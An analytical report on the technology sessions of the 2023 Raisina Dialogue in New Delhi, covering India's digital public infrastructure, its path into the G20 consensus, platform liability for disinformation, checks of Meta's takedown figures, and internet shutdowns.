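# Technology and AI at the Raisina Dialogue 2023

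## The conference, the G20 presidency and the place of technology on the programme

The Raisina Dialogue is India's main annual conference on foreign policy. It began in 2016 and brings politicians, diplomats, military commanders, company executives, academics and journalists to New Delhi for a few days of panels, interviews and private meals. The eighth edition ran from 2 to 4 March 2023 at the Taj Palace Hotel. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated it, and Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni gave the keynote address. Most sessions dealt with war, great-power rivalry, debt, climate or the reform of international institutions. Seven dealt mainly with technology, including digital public services, disinformation before elections and the supply of computer chips.

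### Hosts, money and powers

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, hosts the Dialogue with India's Ministry of External Affairs. Vinay Mohan Kwatra, then foreign secretary and the ministry's senior diplomat, appears among the hosts with ORF's chairman, Sunjoy Joshi, and also spoke on the closing panel. ORF's president, Samir Saran, curated the event. The programme was therefore partly the work of a government with its own positions to promote, but the speakers held opposing views. Russia's foreign minister and several of his sharpest critics spoke within hours of each other.

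Little public information exists about how the conference was funded. The conference's web page, Observer Research Foundation's *Raisina Dialogue* (2023), credits unnamed "institutions, organisations and individuals" with supporting the event. The printed programme, Observer Research Foundation's *Conference Booklet* (2023), ends with a page of partners' logos but lists no sums. One logo belongs to General Atomics, an American maker of military drones, and Vivek Lall, chief executive of General Atomics Global Corporation, opened the panel on the future of conflict. An executive from Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, opened another panel on war. This does not show that either company paid for a slot, but both had a commercial interest in the subject.

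The Dialogue has no power to bind anyone. After the event, the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) published session summaries in its *Conference Report* (2023). The chapter headed "Outcome Statement" describes the inaugural session and contains no commitments. The conference can, however, bring people together and give new projects an audience. ORF used one technology panel to launch a report on data for development. At a breakfast, ORF and the French development agency started a network on sustainable finance in the Indo-Pacific.

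The conference is also linked to bodies that do negotiate, because some of the same people are involved in both. Saran chaired the Indian secretariat of Think20 (T20), the official group of think tanks that advises the G20, the forum of large economies. Amitabh Kant was India's G20 "sherpa", the official who prepares the leaders' summit on the country's behalf. Kant was on the programme for a technology panel on the evening of 4 March and for the opening of a T20 town hall the next morning. If discussions at Raisina influenced policy, they most likely did so through people with roles in both.

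### The G20 in the background

India held the G20 presidency from December 2022 to November 2023. In a curator's note in the ORF booklet, Saran wrote that the year's G20 ambitions had shaped the agenda and that the Dialogue was meant to keep "in step with India's G20 goals". The note's examples are reform of multilateral institutions and lifestyle changes to slow climate change. The programme covered both and also included two main-stage panels about the G20 itself. The note does not mention technology, although one of the seven technology sessions dealt with a subject that India was promoting in the G20.

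The conference came directly after a meeting of the G20's foreign ministers, and the guest list reflects this. By a count of the names in the booklet, 13 of the G20's 19 member countries had a foreign minister on the programme, including the United States, Russia, Japan, Brazil, South Africa and Saudi Arabia. Josep Borrell, the foreign policy chief of the European Union, the G20's twentieth member, also attended.

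They brought their dispute over Ukraine with them. On the morning of 3 March, in a panel on the G20's future, Borrell wanted members to jointly condemn breaches of the international order. Mélanie Joly of Canada argued that other countries had to press Russia harder to end the war before the G20 could turn to reform of the United Nations. About two hours later Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told Joshi that Western sanctions, not Russia's actions, were causing the world's hardship. The next day Nirmala Sitharaman, India's finance minister, played down the division. The ORF report paraphrases her as saying that differences over the war had not overshadowed the problems of poorer countries at the G20 finance ministers' meeting in Bengaluru. Subjects such as digital services probably appealed to India, as G20 chair, because a government's view of them did not have to follow its view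 of the war.

The conference's theme was "Provocation, Uncertainty, Turbulence: Lighthouse in the Tempest?". In a message to participants, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, described the tempest as the after-effects of the pandemic, rising debt, more frequent climate disasters, and a war that was disrupting supplies of fuel, food and fertiliser. Indian officials cast India as the lighthouse, or one of several. The Week's report on the opening, *Modi to inaugurate three-day Raisina Dialogues; Italy PM Giorgia Meloni chief guest*, said this edition mattered more than usual because of India's G20 presidency.

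### Digital public infrastructure, Aadhaar, UPI and JAM

Speakers in several sessions assumed familiarity with India's *digital public infrastructure* (DPI). DPI means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange, on which governments and firms build services. For example, a bank, a clinic and a welfare office can all use the same system to check someone's identity instead of each building its own.

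India's identity system is *Aadhaar*, a number that the state ties to a person's biometric data. Its best-known payment system is the *Unified Payments Interface* (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts by mobile phone. *JAM* stands for the combination of Jan Dhan accounts (bank accounts opened under a government scheme for people who had none), Aadhaar and mobile phones. Baijayant Panda, a national vice-president of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, said at one of the panels that the accounts gave millions of people their first access to formal finance, that the link to Aadhaar cut fraud, and that the phone let people bank from anywhere.

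Suppose the government owes a farmer a subsidy. The paying office uses the farmer's Aadhaar number to send the money to the Jan Dhan account that the bank has linked to it. No official hands over cash, and a middleman who adds an invented name to the list has no Aadhaar number to match it. The farmer checks by phone that the money has arrived, then buys seed by choosing the shop and the amount in a payment app. UPI moves the money between their accounts within moments, even if they use different banks, so the farmer doesn't have to visit a branch.

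That is the system working as its designers intend. It is also the version that India's representatives brought to Raisina.

### The technology sessions

The booklet groups its sessions by format. No other events were held during the main-stage panels. Lunches and dinners were by invitation, with several discussions held at the same time in separate rooms. The "Ideas Pod" was a series of short interviews and small conversations, which the booklet lists without dates. Associated events took place around the conference under separate titles.

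| Day | Session | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Planet Interrupted: Ransomware, Malware, Wolfwarriors | Invitation-only dinner | Algorithms, media and online threats |
| 2 March | Tech4Democracy Asia Venture Day | Associated event | Technology ventures and democracy |
| 3 March | Bytes of Promise: How Can Technology Lift Communities? | Main stage | Digital access and development |
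| 3 March | Materials that Matter: Battle for Securing Critical Supply Chains | Main stage | Minerals and chips |
| 3 March | Deadline 2024: Defending Democracies in the Digital Age | Invitation-only dinner | Elections and disinformation |
| 4 March | Democracy's Eleven: Protecting our Technology Futures | Main stage | Common rules among democracies |
| 4 March | The Quantum Gulf: Seeking Congruence within the Quad | Invitation-only lunch | Cybersecurity and quantum technology |
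| 4 March | The Android Dream: A Collaborative Approach to Building Digital Public Infrastructure | Main stage | DPI |
| 5 March | The Digital Revolution: Inclusive Growth and Digital Public Infrastructure | Associated event (T20 town hall) | DPI and the G20 |
| No date | Supply Unchained: Materials and Digital Futures | Ideas Pod | Supply chains |
| No date | Women First: Leadership in the 4IR | Ideas Pod | Women in technology |
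| No date | Chip Wars: Chasing Critical Technologies | Ideas Pod | Semiconductors |
| No date | Serving the Next 6 Billion: Fanning the FinTech Revolution | Ideas Pod | Digital finance |
| No date | The Critical Technologies Tracker: The Global Race for Future Power | Ideas Pod | National research strength |

The printed programme for 2 to 4 March listed 51 items, including the inauguration, ministers' remarks and closed meals. Seven of them, or about 14 per cent, were mainly about technology. The share was similar in the Ideas Pod, at five of 40, and higher on the main stage, at four of 17 panels. A broader count would also include the closing panel, on how countries should choose between "corporate Big Tech and state-dominated Red Tech"; the panel on future conflict, which covered drones and algorithms; and a closed breakfast on new weapons.

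Artificial intelligence was less prominent on the programme and had no panel of its own. "The Android Dream", despite its name, was about DPI. The only item with AI as its stated subject was one of six talks at a breakfast on 4 March, which covered what tools such as ChatGPT might do to politics and diplomacy. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about three months earlier, and the organisers had evidently built most of their agenda around older concerns. AI also came up in other discussions, and Meloni named its ethics among the challenges of the age.

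Companies were well represented. Five of the seven sessions had a speaker or moderator from a technology or payments firm. Microsoft appeared twice, and Meta, YouTube and Mastercard once each, among others. The firms under discussion also took part in the dinner on elections and the panel on common rules for democracies.

On the ORF event page, the organisers used one of five themes to criticise technology for exercising power across borders while answering only to shareholders. They then asked whether the world needs a global system for regulating multinational companies, or whether like-minded countries should form "digital clubs". The programme included sessions on both approaches. The DPI panel envisaged a "Global Digital Commons" open to everyone. "Democracy's Eleven" was about the D11, the programme's name for a proposed club of eleven democracies that would agree on common technology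 rules. The lunch on quantum technology concerned the Quad, the grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States.

Joshi, ORF's chairman, had already rejected the club approach that two of the technology sessions went on to explore. Joshi's is the only one of the four messages that open the booklet to deal with technology at any length. It describes an "Age of the Intelligent Machine" that arrives quietly, through protocols and self-learning algorithms written by private firms. Joshi also calls small groups of trusted states "gated communities" and judges them fatally flawed, because problems no longer stay within such groups. The tension is real for India, which wanted both to speak for the whole developing world at the G20 and to belong to a small circle of trusted technology partners.

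### The written record

The booklet and the report make up the main written record. The booklet dates from before the event, so it shows what the organisers wanted to ask and whom they expected, and ORF cautions in it that the schedule could still change. The report shows what ORF's researchers took from the discussions. It summarises 41 sessions, usually in two pages each, and most of the summaries are signed by a rapporteur and linked to a video.

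Six of the seven technology sessions have such a summary. "Planet Interrupted", the Ideas Pod conversations and the T20 town hall do not, so the two documents give only their titles and planned speakers, with printed questions for some. ORF posted videos of two sessions labelled invitation-only, the dinner on elections and the lunch on the Quad.

Some speakers differed from those planned. The booklet lists Armenia's foreign minister, Ararat Mirzoyan, on a panel about the United Nations, but the summary lists a deputy minister, Mnatsakan Safaryan. At a breakfast for think tanks from the BRICS countries, Hongqiao Liu replaced Haihong Gao. The agenda ORF reprinted at the back of the report still has the old names, so the list above each summary is the better guide. The planned and reported speakers match for the panels on development, supply chains, elections, the D11 and the Quad.

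The bigger difficulty is that the rapporteurs, who worked for the host, mostly paraphrased and did not always separate a speaker's view from their own. In the summary of "Bytes of Promise", an explanation of UPI follows a remark by the United Arab Emirates' minister for artificial intelligence, and a reader cannot tell whether the explanation is the minister's or the rapporteur's. The summary of the Quad foreign ministers' panel attributes no statement to any of the four by name.

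The report also contains plain errors. Its summary of the election session dates the Capitol riot to 2020 instead of January 2021. Another summary gives the growth in India's goods trade as 25 trillion dollars, a few lines before giving the total for 2022 as one trillion. The attendance figure is also less reliable than it looks. Before the event, ORF wrote that people from about 100 countries would gather, and the report repeats that sentence in the past tense.

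## Digital public infrastructure and technology for development

Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, briefly made the case for DPI in a session on leadership on 3 March. The Observer Research Foundation quotes him as saying that the poorest countries "don't have to replicate the legacy systems of developed countries". With the right technology and help, he argued, they could bypass those systems in health, education and government. Development specialists call this leapfrogging. Their usual example is the many villages that went from having no phones to having mobile phones, without landlines in between.

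Other speakers explained the steps in the argument that Blair left out. Shared basic systems keep a poor country from paying repeatedly for the same functions and ending up with systems that don't connect. If the government also publishes the technical standards, firms can add services and other governments can copy the design.

At the opening dinner, Bill Gates said that other countries could replicate the innovations under discussion because they used open standards. Kyungjin Song, of the Innovative Economy Forum in South Korea, said that UPI had widened access to finance, and expected digital infrastructure to help people claim their rights and benefits. On the closing panel, Kwatra, the foreign secretary, said that India had chosen open technology over closed, and public goods over private gain. He credited the digital programme with reducing corruption and increasing transparency, and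 thought that other developing countries could adopt or adapt parts of it.

The argument is good, but it assumes that people have a device and a connection, that identity checks are accurate, and that someone keeps the data safe. Judging by ORF's summaries, the speakers at Raisina talked a great deal about connectivity and very little about failed identity checks or leaked data.

### Who can get online

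"Bytes of Promise", held on the afternoon of 3 March, started from the organisers' claim that almost half the world lacks basic digital opportunities, including internet access. The organisers asked what keeps technology from reaching the communities and small firms that need it most.

Ali Sabry, Sri Lanka's foreign minister, blamed inconsistent policy and the price of technology and devices. Sabry said Sri Lanka had a lively start-up scene and a skilled young workforce, but neither helps a household that can't afford a smartphone. This is a problem for the leapfrogging argument, because even a free payment app requires a phone, a data plan and a bank account.

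Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for artificial intelligence, saw an opportunity in new ways of connecting people, such as the satellite internet service Starlink. On this view, governments should pay for rural broadband and encourage competition among telecoms firms. Satellites can reach places where no company would lay a cable, but they don't lower the price of phones.

Ayoade Alakija, a World Health Organization special envoy who also helped lead the African Union's vaccine delivery alliance, wanted to start with what a particular community needs. Alakija argued that access is only real at the community level, and that developing countries should have their own platforms for sharing what they learn. Gautam Aggarwal, who ran Mastercard's South Asian business, named accessibility, problem-solving and safety as three pillars, but the summary does not record what Mastercard proposed to do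 about them. Aggarwal also had a commercial interest in the subject, since UPI payments do not require a card.

Baijayant Panda, of India's governing party, offered JAM as proof that a large, poor country could solve the problem. He said that, besides the gains in banking and fraud control, JAM had opened formal credit and insurance to small firms that used to depend on exploitative lenders. On farming, the claim was only that JAM "has the potential" to reduce waste and make supply chains more efficient.

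Research on Aadhaar is less encouraging. *Unpacking Digital Public Infrastructure*, a July 2023 T20 India policy brief by Aarushi Gupta and Aman Nair, cites studies of biometric checks in Indian welfare schemes. On average, the checks alone made no significant difference to the value of the goods households received or to the amount lost on the way. But they made benefits costlier to collect and excluded some eligible people.

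Fingerprint checks at ration shops could deny people grain they are entitled to and still fail to stop theft. Suppose a widow has a right to five kilos of grain a month. If the scanner can't read her worn fingertips, or the network is down, she goes home with nothing although her name is on the list. Her neighbour's scan works, but the shopkeeper hands over four kilos and records five, which the identity check doesn't detect.

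These findings concern goods, so they don't refute what Panda said about bank accounts and fraud. But Panda's account, at least as summarized, leaves out people whom the system wrongly turns away, and welfare schemes are meant for the people this harms most.

The same session produced the conference's main evidence that India's model was spreading. Singapore, Bhutan and the UAE were already testing or introducing systems that used UPI, according to a passage that may be Al Olama's or the rapporteur's own. But using UPI abroad can mean just that Indian travellers pay foreign shops through their usual app. That helps the travellers and the shops, but it does much less for local people without bank accounts than a domestic payment system would.

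### Privacy and private firms

"The Android Dream", a forty-minute panel on the evening of 4 March, dealt directly with digital public infrastructure. The printed agenda lists Abhishek Singh, head of the Indian government's National e-Governance Division, as moderator. The list above ORF's summary instead gives Arvind Gupta of the Digital India Foundation, and the summary describes him asking the panel a question.

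Amitabh Kant, India's G20 sherpa, said that for two decades innovation had come from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta because they could collect users' data and profit from it. He argued that Europe then overcorrected by putting privacy ahead of innovation, and that India had avoided both mistakes by building publicly owned infrastructure on which private firms could innovate without compromising confidentiality. His examples were UPI and CoWIN, the online platform India used for COVID-19 vaccinations.

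Kant also said that India made 11 times as many payments as the United States and four times as many digital payments as China, while more than four billion people in 133 countries still lacked fast digital payments. India has more than four times as many people as the United States, so if Kant was counting transactions, the gap per person is closer to two and a half to one. The totals also don't show who is making the payments. Gupta and Nair complain that research on DPI has mostly measured how many people sign up, and they ask for long-term studies of how the systems affect people's lives.

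Kant's claim about confidentiality is the weakest part of his case. Gupta and Nair report that large sets of Aadhaar data have leaked several times since the system began, and researchers have raised similar concerns about UPI. India had not yet passed its personal data bill when Kant spoke. A shared system saves money because many services rely on it, but this also means that one leak can expose people in many places at once.

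Gupta and Nair also find a tension in what advocates of DPI say about companies. In Europe and the United States, advocates tend to favour public digital systems to limit the power of large technology firms. In poorer countries the usual aim is development, often with private firms delivering the services. Indian advocates make both arguments, especially about payments and online shopping. They say that public systems will loosen the hold of foreign companies and that Indian companies will build on them. If the state cannot supervise those Indian companies properly, it may recreate the problem it set out to solve. Open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, does not remove that risk by itself.

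*Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure* (Chaudhuri, 2023) defends DPI but accepts that badly built systems can lead to data breaches and misuse of personal information. It proposes building them better, with common principles that separate good DPI from bad, steady funding, and technical help for governments that need it. Rudra Chaudhuri, a DPI enthusiast, then directed Carnegie India, a think tank that hosts an annual technology summit with India's foreign ministry. His proposal is sensible for a country that has yet to start, but it is less help in India, where the systems already operate across the population and the government has to repair them while people depend on them.

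The panel's other speakers attached more conditions than Kant did. Andreas Schaal of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, said that much of the world still lacked the basic infrastructure. Schaal wanted international agreements to make national systems work together, and warned against apps that merely become new versions of documents, presumably because people would have to manage incompatible apps as they once managed papers.

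Keyzom Ngodup Massally, head of digital programmes at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), cared less about any particular technology than about whether countries could connect and reuse it, and wanted the discussion to cover rights, inclusion and the environment. Usta Kaitesi, chief executive of the Rwanda Governance Board, said that Africa started from a historical disadvantage and had to learn to build DPI around its citizens. Kaitesi credited the digital system Rwanda used to organise COVID-19 vaccinations with making the rollout easier and giving users more privacy. But the country also had to teach people to use technology, through efforts such as its Connect Rwanda campaign. Kaitesi considered access the main issue, and Sabry had opened with it the day before.

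### Eight projects that use data

ORF used "Bytes of Promise" to launch a book on smaller digital projects, which it published with Reliance Foundation, the charitable arm of the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries. The introduction, which appears on the page for T20 India's *Micro Matters*, describes eight projects by Indian civil-society organisations. Each project collects "micro data" (data about individuals, households, villages or districts) to guide its next steps.

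CottonAce, an app from the non-profit Wadhwani AI, uses AI to analyse pictures of pests that cotton farmers upload from the field, and immediately sends back advice. In Rajasthan and Madhya Pradesh, officials follow the care of mothers and newborns on a dashboard and step in when a health centre falls behind. The health organisation PATH began a tuberculosis programme in Mumbai that the government later extended nationwide.

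The editors draw eight lessons from these cases. Some are general, such as planning for growth from the start and working with many partners. The advice on poor connections is more useful, because it deals with the people leapfrogging tends to miss, such as the widow sent home from the ration shop. Anudip Foundation, which trains women in digital skills, went back to paper forms where the internet was unreliable. The team behind Mindspark, a learning platform for schoolchildren, sent audio clips and text-message questions. The maternal health project gave staff SIM cards and built an offline version of its app.

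Several of the organisations told the editors that Indians tend to trust the government most with their data. This trust is surprising given the Aadhaar leaks. The editors conclude that non-governmental groups must be especially careful with privacy. They cite Digital Green, which uploads farmers' details only after they consent, and Wadhwani AI, which tries to limit the personal information its app needs.

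The book is better as a source of ideas than as evidence that data projects work. Its publishers chose the cases and call them "stories of innovation and triumph", and one of the eight, on flood preparedness in Assam, is Reliance Foundation's own. These case studies can show how a team solved a problem but not what would have happened without the project, and readers can learn little from a collection of successes about why other projects fail. Reliance Foundation's *Key lessons on 'data for development' in book launched at Raisina Dialogue* (2023) reports that the foundation's chief executive, Jagannatha Kumar, presented the cases at the launch as examples of a core priority of India's G20 presidency.

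### From the town hall to the G20

The T20 town hall on 5 March brought DPI into a formal G20 setting. The organisers asked whether G20 members could work together on digital infrastructure that improves people's livelihoods, and how they could use data for development. They chose two opening presenters who were unlikely to question the DPI model: Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the Indian technology think tank iSPIRT, and Karthik Raghupathy, head of strategy at the payments company PhonePe.

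Sharma, however, also chaired the T20 task force on DPI, under which Gupta and Nair's critical brief appeared four months later. India's own G20 process thus included the serious objection that nobody had settled what DPI was. Gupta and Nair observe that some definitions mostly list virtues, such as inclusion and accountability, while others list successful examples, usually identity and payments. If inclusion is part of the definition, an identity system that excludes people can always be dismissed as "not really" DPI, so its failures never count against the idea. Success in payments also doesn't show that the same approach will suit schools or hospitals.

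Government negotiators were struggling with the same question. Chaudhuri describes four meetings of the G20's digital economy working group, the first in February, before the Raisina Dialogue opened. In April, officials and experts expected a loose paragraph on DPI at best. By June, 19 of the 20 delegations were close to agreement. India held dozens of separate talks with G20 members and included DPI in joint statements with the European Union, the United States and France. Ministers also tried the payment system on Indian streets, scanning a code to buy fruit and vegetables.

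The G20's digital ministers met in Bengaluru on 19 August 2023. All members accepted the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) except for one paragraph, which was included as the chair's summary. Such broad agreement was unusual in a year when the war in Ukraine divided the group, and the German Marshall Fund's *The G20 Gathers* describes the agreement on digital public infrastructure as a rare point of consensus before the leaders' summit.

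The ministers described DPI as shared digital systems that "should be secure and interoperable" and that give fair access to services across society. They said these systems should operate under applicable law, encourage inclusion and competition, and respect human rights. This gave governments the common definition that Gupta and Nair wanted, but much of it lists desirable qualities, which they had criticized earlier definitions for doing.

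The ministers' wording on openness is weaker than the speeches at Raisina. They wrote that DPI "can be built on open standards", and Chaudhuri notes that they also allowed for proprietary software, which a company owns and controls. Chaudhuri thinks private-sector interests were critical for many countries. The compromise made agreement easier, but it removes a step from the argument that Gates and Kwatra had made, because a government can't simply copy a system that belongs to a company.

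The leaders endorsed the result in New Delhi in September. According to The Morung Express' *G20 Delhi declaration welcomes India's plan*, they welcomed "a voluntary and suggested framework" for developing, deploying and governing DPI. They said that safe, accountable and inclusive DPI should respect human rights, personal data, privacy and intellectual property. Gupta and Nair had also asked for suitability tests before a government builds DPI, and for guidelines on public consultation and parliamentary debate, but the declaration isn't binding and can't compel a government to adopt either. Chaudhuri replies that a framework doesn't need enforcement, because what DPI lacked was recognition and a shared vocabulary. That may be enough to help a willing government, but a citizen whose data has leaked still has only national law to rely on.

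There is no evidence that the Raisina panels changed these texts. Chaudhuri's account of the negotiations does not mention the conference, and the leaders' reference to "Data for Development" repeats a commitment they made in Bali in November 2022, months before the launch of *Micro Matters*. Kant and UNDP, Massally's employer, were involved in both the conference and the G20's work. According to UNDP's *G20 Digital Ministers Recognize Digital Public Infrastructure as an Accelerator* (2023), the agency was India's "knowledge partner" on DPI and launched two guides to the subject with India on the day the ministers reached their agreement.

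### The position in 2026

How far DPI has spread since then depends on how it is defined. Under the G20's broad definition, a country might qualify with an instant payment system but no digital identity, or the reverse. In 2023 Chaudhuri was already considering how to take the approach to a hundred or more countries, and India had proposed a voluntary One Future Alliance to coordinate the work. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a record of a discussion in New Delhi that February, suggests that interest was wide but progress uneven.

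Robert Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer, said that the agency was helping several countries put a "universal DPI safeguards framework" into practice. Much like the critics in 2023, Opp argued that a system that reaches a whole population quickly also spreads its faults quickly, and that a government that measures only efficiency will probably leave people out. Opp said that these problems should be dealt with at the design stage. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank pointed to places, including parts of sub-Saharan Africa, where mobile networks exist but few people use them for digital services, so the coverage that Al Olama had stressed at Raisina was evidently not enough.

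Three years after Sabry described Sri Lanka's difficulties, the country was again on the panel, with Hans Wijayasuriya representing its government. Wijayasuriya expected big advances in DPI and AI within two or three years, but said that a country needs clean data, reliable links between systems and capable institutions before it adds AI to its public services. Wijayasuriya added that Sri Lanka still had to keep its skilled workers and establish data-protection bodies that people trust.

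## Online platforms, disinformation and elections

The main dispute in the sessions on online platforms was over who should answer for what people post there. The state doesn't own these platforms, whereas the sessions on digital infrastructure concerned a system that the state had built and asked people to trust.

The first was a dinner on 2 March called "Planet Interrupted". Its title mentioned ransomware and malware, but its printed questions were mostly about the media. The Observer Research Foundation asked who controls the "information pipes" and how democracies could protect themselves from "algorithm-driven invisible censors". Most of the planned speakers worked on cybersecurity or digital policy: Sanjay Bahl of India's computer emergency response team, Manon Le Blanc of the EU's diplomatic service, Hoda Al Khzaimi of New York University in the UAE, Mallory Knodel of the Center for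 Democracy and Technology, and Kamilia Amdouni of the CyberPeace Institute. Kaja Ciglic of Microsoft was due to moderate. The next evening's programme raised the possibility that governments, rather than algorithms, might be the censors.

### Who answers for a post

The dinner on 3 March was called "Deadline 2024" after the elections expected the following year in India, the United States, Britain and the European Union.

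In most democracies, if a newspaper falsely reports that a candidate took a bribe, the candidate can sue the newspaper. If someone posts the same story on Facebook, the candidate can sue that person, but the law generally protects the company as long as it meets certain conditions, such as removing unlawful posts when a court orders it to. Lawyers call this protection *safe harbour*, and in India it comes from Section 79 of the Information Technology Act.

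Shivnath Thukral, Meta's head of public policy in India, broadly defended this arrangement. He accepted that companies must deal with unlawful and harmful content, but said that "we cannot decide that one is true and the other is false". He argued that bad actors existed before Facebook, and that a company can offer technical solutions but can't solve a country's political problems.

Thukral summed up Meta's approach as "remove, reduce, and inform". The company removes posts that break its rules, shows some misleading posts to fewer people, and adds context to others. Meta can delete a network of fake accounts without judging whether their posts are true, because the owners are pretending to be other people. But somebody has to decide that a story is false before Meta shows it to fewer people for that reason, and Meta has paid outside fact-checkers to make that decision.

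Manuel Muniz, a dean at IE University in Spain, expected the law to change so that companies "in the business of structuring the public debate" would bear the same kind of liability as traditional media. A platform does something close to an editor's job when its software selects which posts millions of people see, even though it doesn't write them.

Platforms can't read every post before it appears, the way an editor reads an article before printing it. A company that might have to pay damages for any post has good reason to delete whatever looks risky, including an accurate report about a politician who threatens to sue. A narrower rule would make platforms liable for what they recommend but not for everything they host. India was considering a similar rule by late 2026.

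Lisa Singh, head of the Australia-India Institute, liked that platforms let candidates reach particular voters, but wanted governments to lead on regulation because the companies would not. Sumit Seth, an Indian foreign ministry official, blamed algorithms that favour clicks and screen time, but his remedy was to educate users through public campaigns on "digital hygiene" and lessons in schools.

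Rachel Rizzo of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wanted companies to get to know local election workers early, so that an official who sees a fake notice that polling day has moved already knows whom to call. This was the most modest proposal at the dinner and probably the easiest to carry out, since it needs no new law or agreed definition of disinformation.

Thukral also said that Meta leaves many decisions to users, who can report or block what they don't like. The moderator, Kanchan Gupta, objected that this puts too much of the burden on individuals and too little on companies.

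### Checking Meta's figures

According to the Observer Research Foundation, Thukral said that in 2022 Facebook took down 200 networks engaged in "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", across 68 countries and 42 languages. Meta uses the term for groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them.

The numbers are right, but Meta's own review, *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022), gives them as totals since 2017. Facebook's *Threat Report* (2021) had counted more than 150 networks by May 2021, which leaves roughly 50 for the next year and a half. Either Thukral or the rapporteur presented a total for several years as a total for one year.

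The ORF summary of the dinner lists "disruptive foreign influence" among the threats to the 2024 elections. But Nimmo and Agranovich report that two-thirds of the networks wholly or partly targeted people in their own country, rising to about 90 per cent in the Asia-Pacific region. Meta had caught government agencies using fake accounts to target their own populations in Malaysia, Nicaragua, Thailand and Uganda, and Singh's advice that governments should lead is harder to follow in such cases. One network in Mexico supported two rivals for the same post.

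Meta's *Scam prevention* confirms Thukral's figure of 1.3 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2022, down from 1.5 billion in the previous quarter. The figure includes only accounts that Meta acted against, so it doesn't show how many the company missed.

He also mentioned 9.6 million fake accounts on WhatsApp, which Meta owns. This figure may cover only India and count banned accounts rather than fake ones. NDTV (2022) and NDTV's *WhatsApp Bans 36.77 Lakh Accounts In India December Last Year* (2023) report how many accounts with Indian phone numbers WhatsApp banned each month, and the total for the quarter is very close to Thukral's figure.

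| Month in 2022 | Indian accounts banned | Banned before any user report |
|---|---|---|
| October | 2,324,000 | 811,000 |
| November | 3,716,000 | 990,000 |
| December | 3,677,000 | 1,389,000 |
| Total | 9,717,000 | 3,190,000 |

WhatsApp banned only about a third of these accounts before a user reported them. This supports Gupta's point, at least for a service whose encryption stops the company from reading private messages. The figures are public because India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 require large platforms to publish compliance reports. A reporting requirement like this lets outsiders check a company's claims without giving officials any say over what people read.

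### Eleven democracies, few common rules

For "Democracy's Eleven", a main-stage session on the morning of 4 March, the organisers asked how democracies could agree on free speech and permissible content, and whether "rules designed in California" could become acceptable global norms.

Neither the booklet nor the conference report names the D11 countries. The term probably comes from Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, who in *G7 Summit is a chance to show the world our values* (2021) described the G7 countries and their guests India, South Korea, Australia and South Africa as "a Democratic XI", like a football or cricket team. The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. An earlier group, the D10, had the same members as the D11 except South Africa, according to Sherman. If this was the list of D11 countries ORF had in mind, agreement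 on speech would be hard, since Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but protected by the American constitution.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for information technology, had the clearest position, wanting an open, safe and trusted internet with platforms accountable in every country where they do business. Daily Excelsior's *Electronics, innovation undergoing change, like-minded nations should work together* (2023) reports that he named nine categories of forbidden content, from child sexual abuse material to misinformation. Platforms had to act on all nine to keep safe harbour and "continue to pretend that they are not publishers". He hoped other countries would adopt India's principles.

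But misinformation is harder to identify than images of child abuse, which moderators can usually recognise and nobody has a legitimate reason to post. It is especially hard to identify during a riot or an epidemic, when early reports conflict and the official version may be wrong. A rule that works well for abuse images can do a lot of damage when a government applies it to misinformation.

Leslie Miller of YouTube accepted that companies share responsibility for what spreads on their services and wanted them to work with governments and civil society. Miller also asked for a more nuanced discussion of misinformation, because bad actors keep changing their methods and policies have to change with them. That is true, but the argument also serves YouTube's interest in writing its own rules.

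The other speakers said more about trade and cooperation than about speech. Kris Lovejoy of Kyndryl, an IT services company, criticised strict data localisation, which requires firms to store people's data inside the country. Lovejoy argued that it made countries less competitive and kept companies from importing new technology. Lovejoy preferred common international standards that governments put into practice. Kyndryl would benefit from such standards because it runs computer systems for clients in many countries.

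Mihoko Matsubara of the Japanese telecoms company NTT wanted technology policy to be transparent, open and market-driven, and thought India could help spread technology fairly among poorer democracies. Frank Müller-Rosentritt, a German member of parliament, wanted the D11 to include neighbouring countries in its solutions instead of only competing with them. Danielle Cave of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute moderated the discussion. Judging by ORF's summary, nobody proposed a specific content rule for all eleven countries to adopt.

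### When the government decides what is false

The programme for "Deadline 2024" included the question of where the fight against disinformation stops and the fight against governments "misusing censorship" begins. ORF's summary includes the question but no answer.

The question was also awkward for the moderator, Gupta, who was a senior adviser at India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting. The Hindu (2023) reports that in January the government had proposed to bar platforms from carrying posts that the ministry's fact-checking unit flagged as fake. The newspaper adds that the unit had sometimes treated an official denial as proof that a news report was wrong.

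Under the proposal, if a reporter wrote that a public hospital had run out of oxygen and the health ministry denied it, the unit could have labelled the story fake and platforms would have had to take it down, even if the reporter had photographs of the empty cylinders. Thukral raised the problem of who decides what is true, and here the government would have decided, even though the story embarrassed it.

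Chandrasekhar rejected such criticism of the IT rules at the D11 panel. He said the government would protect citizens' fundamental rights but also had a duty to keep the internet safe. Asked about internet shutdowns, he argued that they were lawful and exceptional, and that they were among the smallest in the world as a share of India's internet users.

That last argument is weak because, by Chandrasekhar's own count, India had 800 million people online, so a shutdown affecting one per cent of them cuts off eight million. The Hindu cites a Software Freedom Law Center tracker that counted 75 shutdowns in 2022, and mentions an earlier one in Jammu and Kashmir that lasted 18 months. A shutdown stops more than social media. A shopkeeper who takes UPI payments can lose customers until the connection returns, and a ration shop may be unable to check fingerprints.

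India's record of shutdowns shows that an elected government can cut people off from the internet when it wants to, although Seth had said at the dinner the evening before that autocracies can wall off their internet and democracies can't. India has nothing like China's permanent controls, however, and its courts and newspapers can challenge a shutdown.

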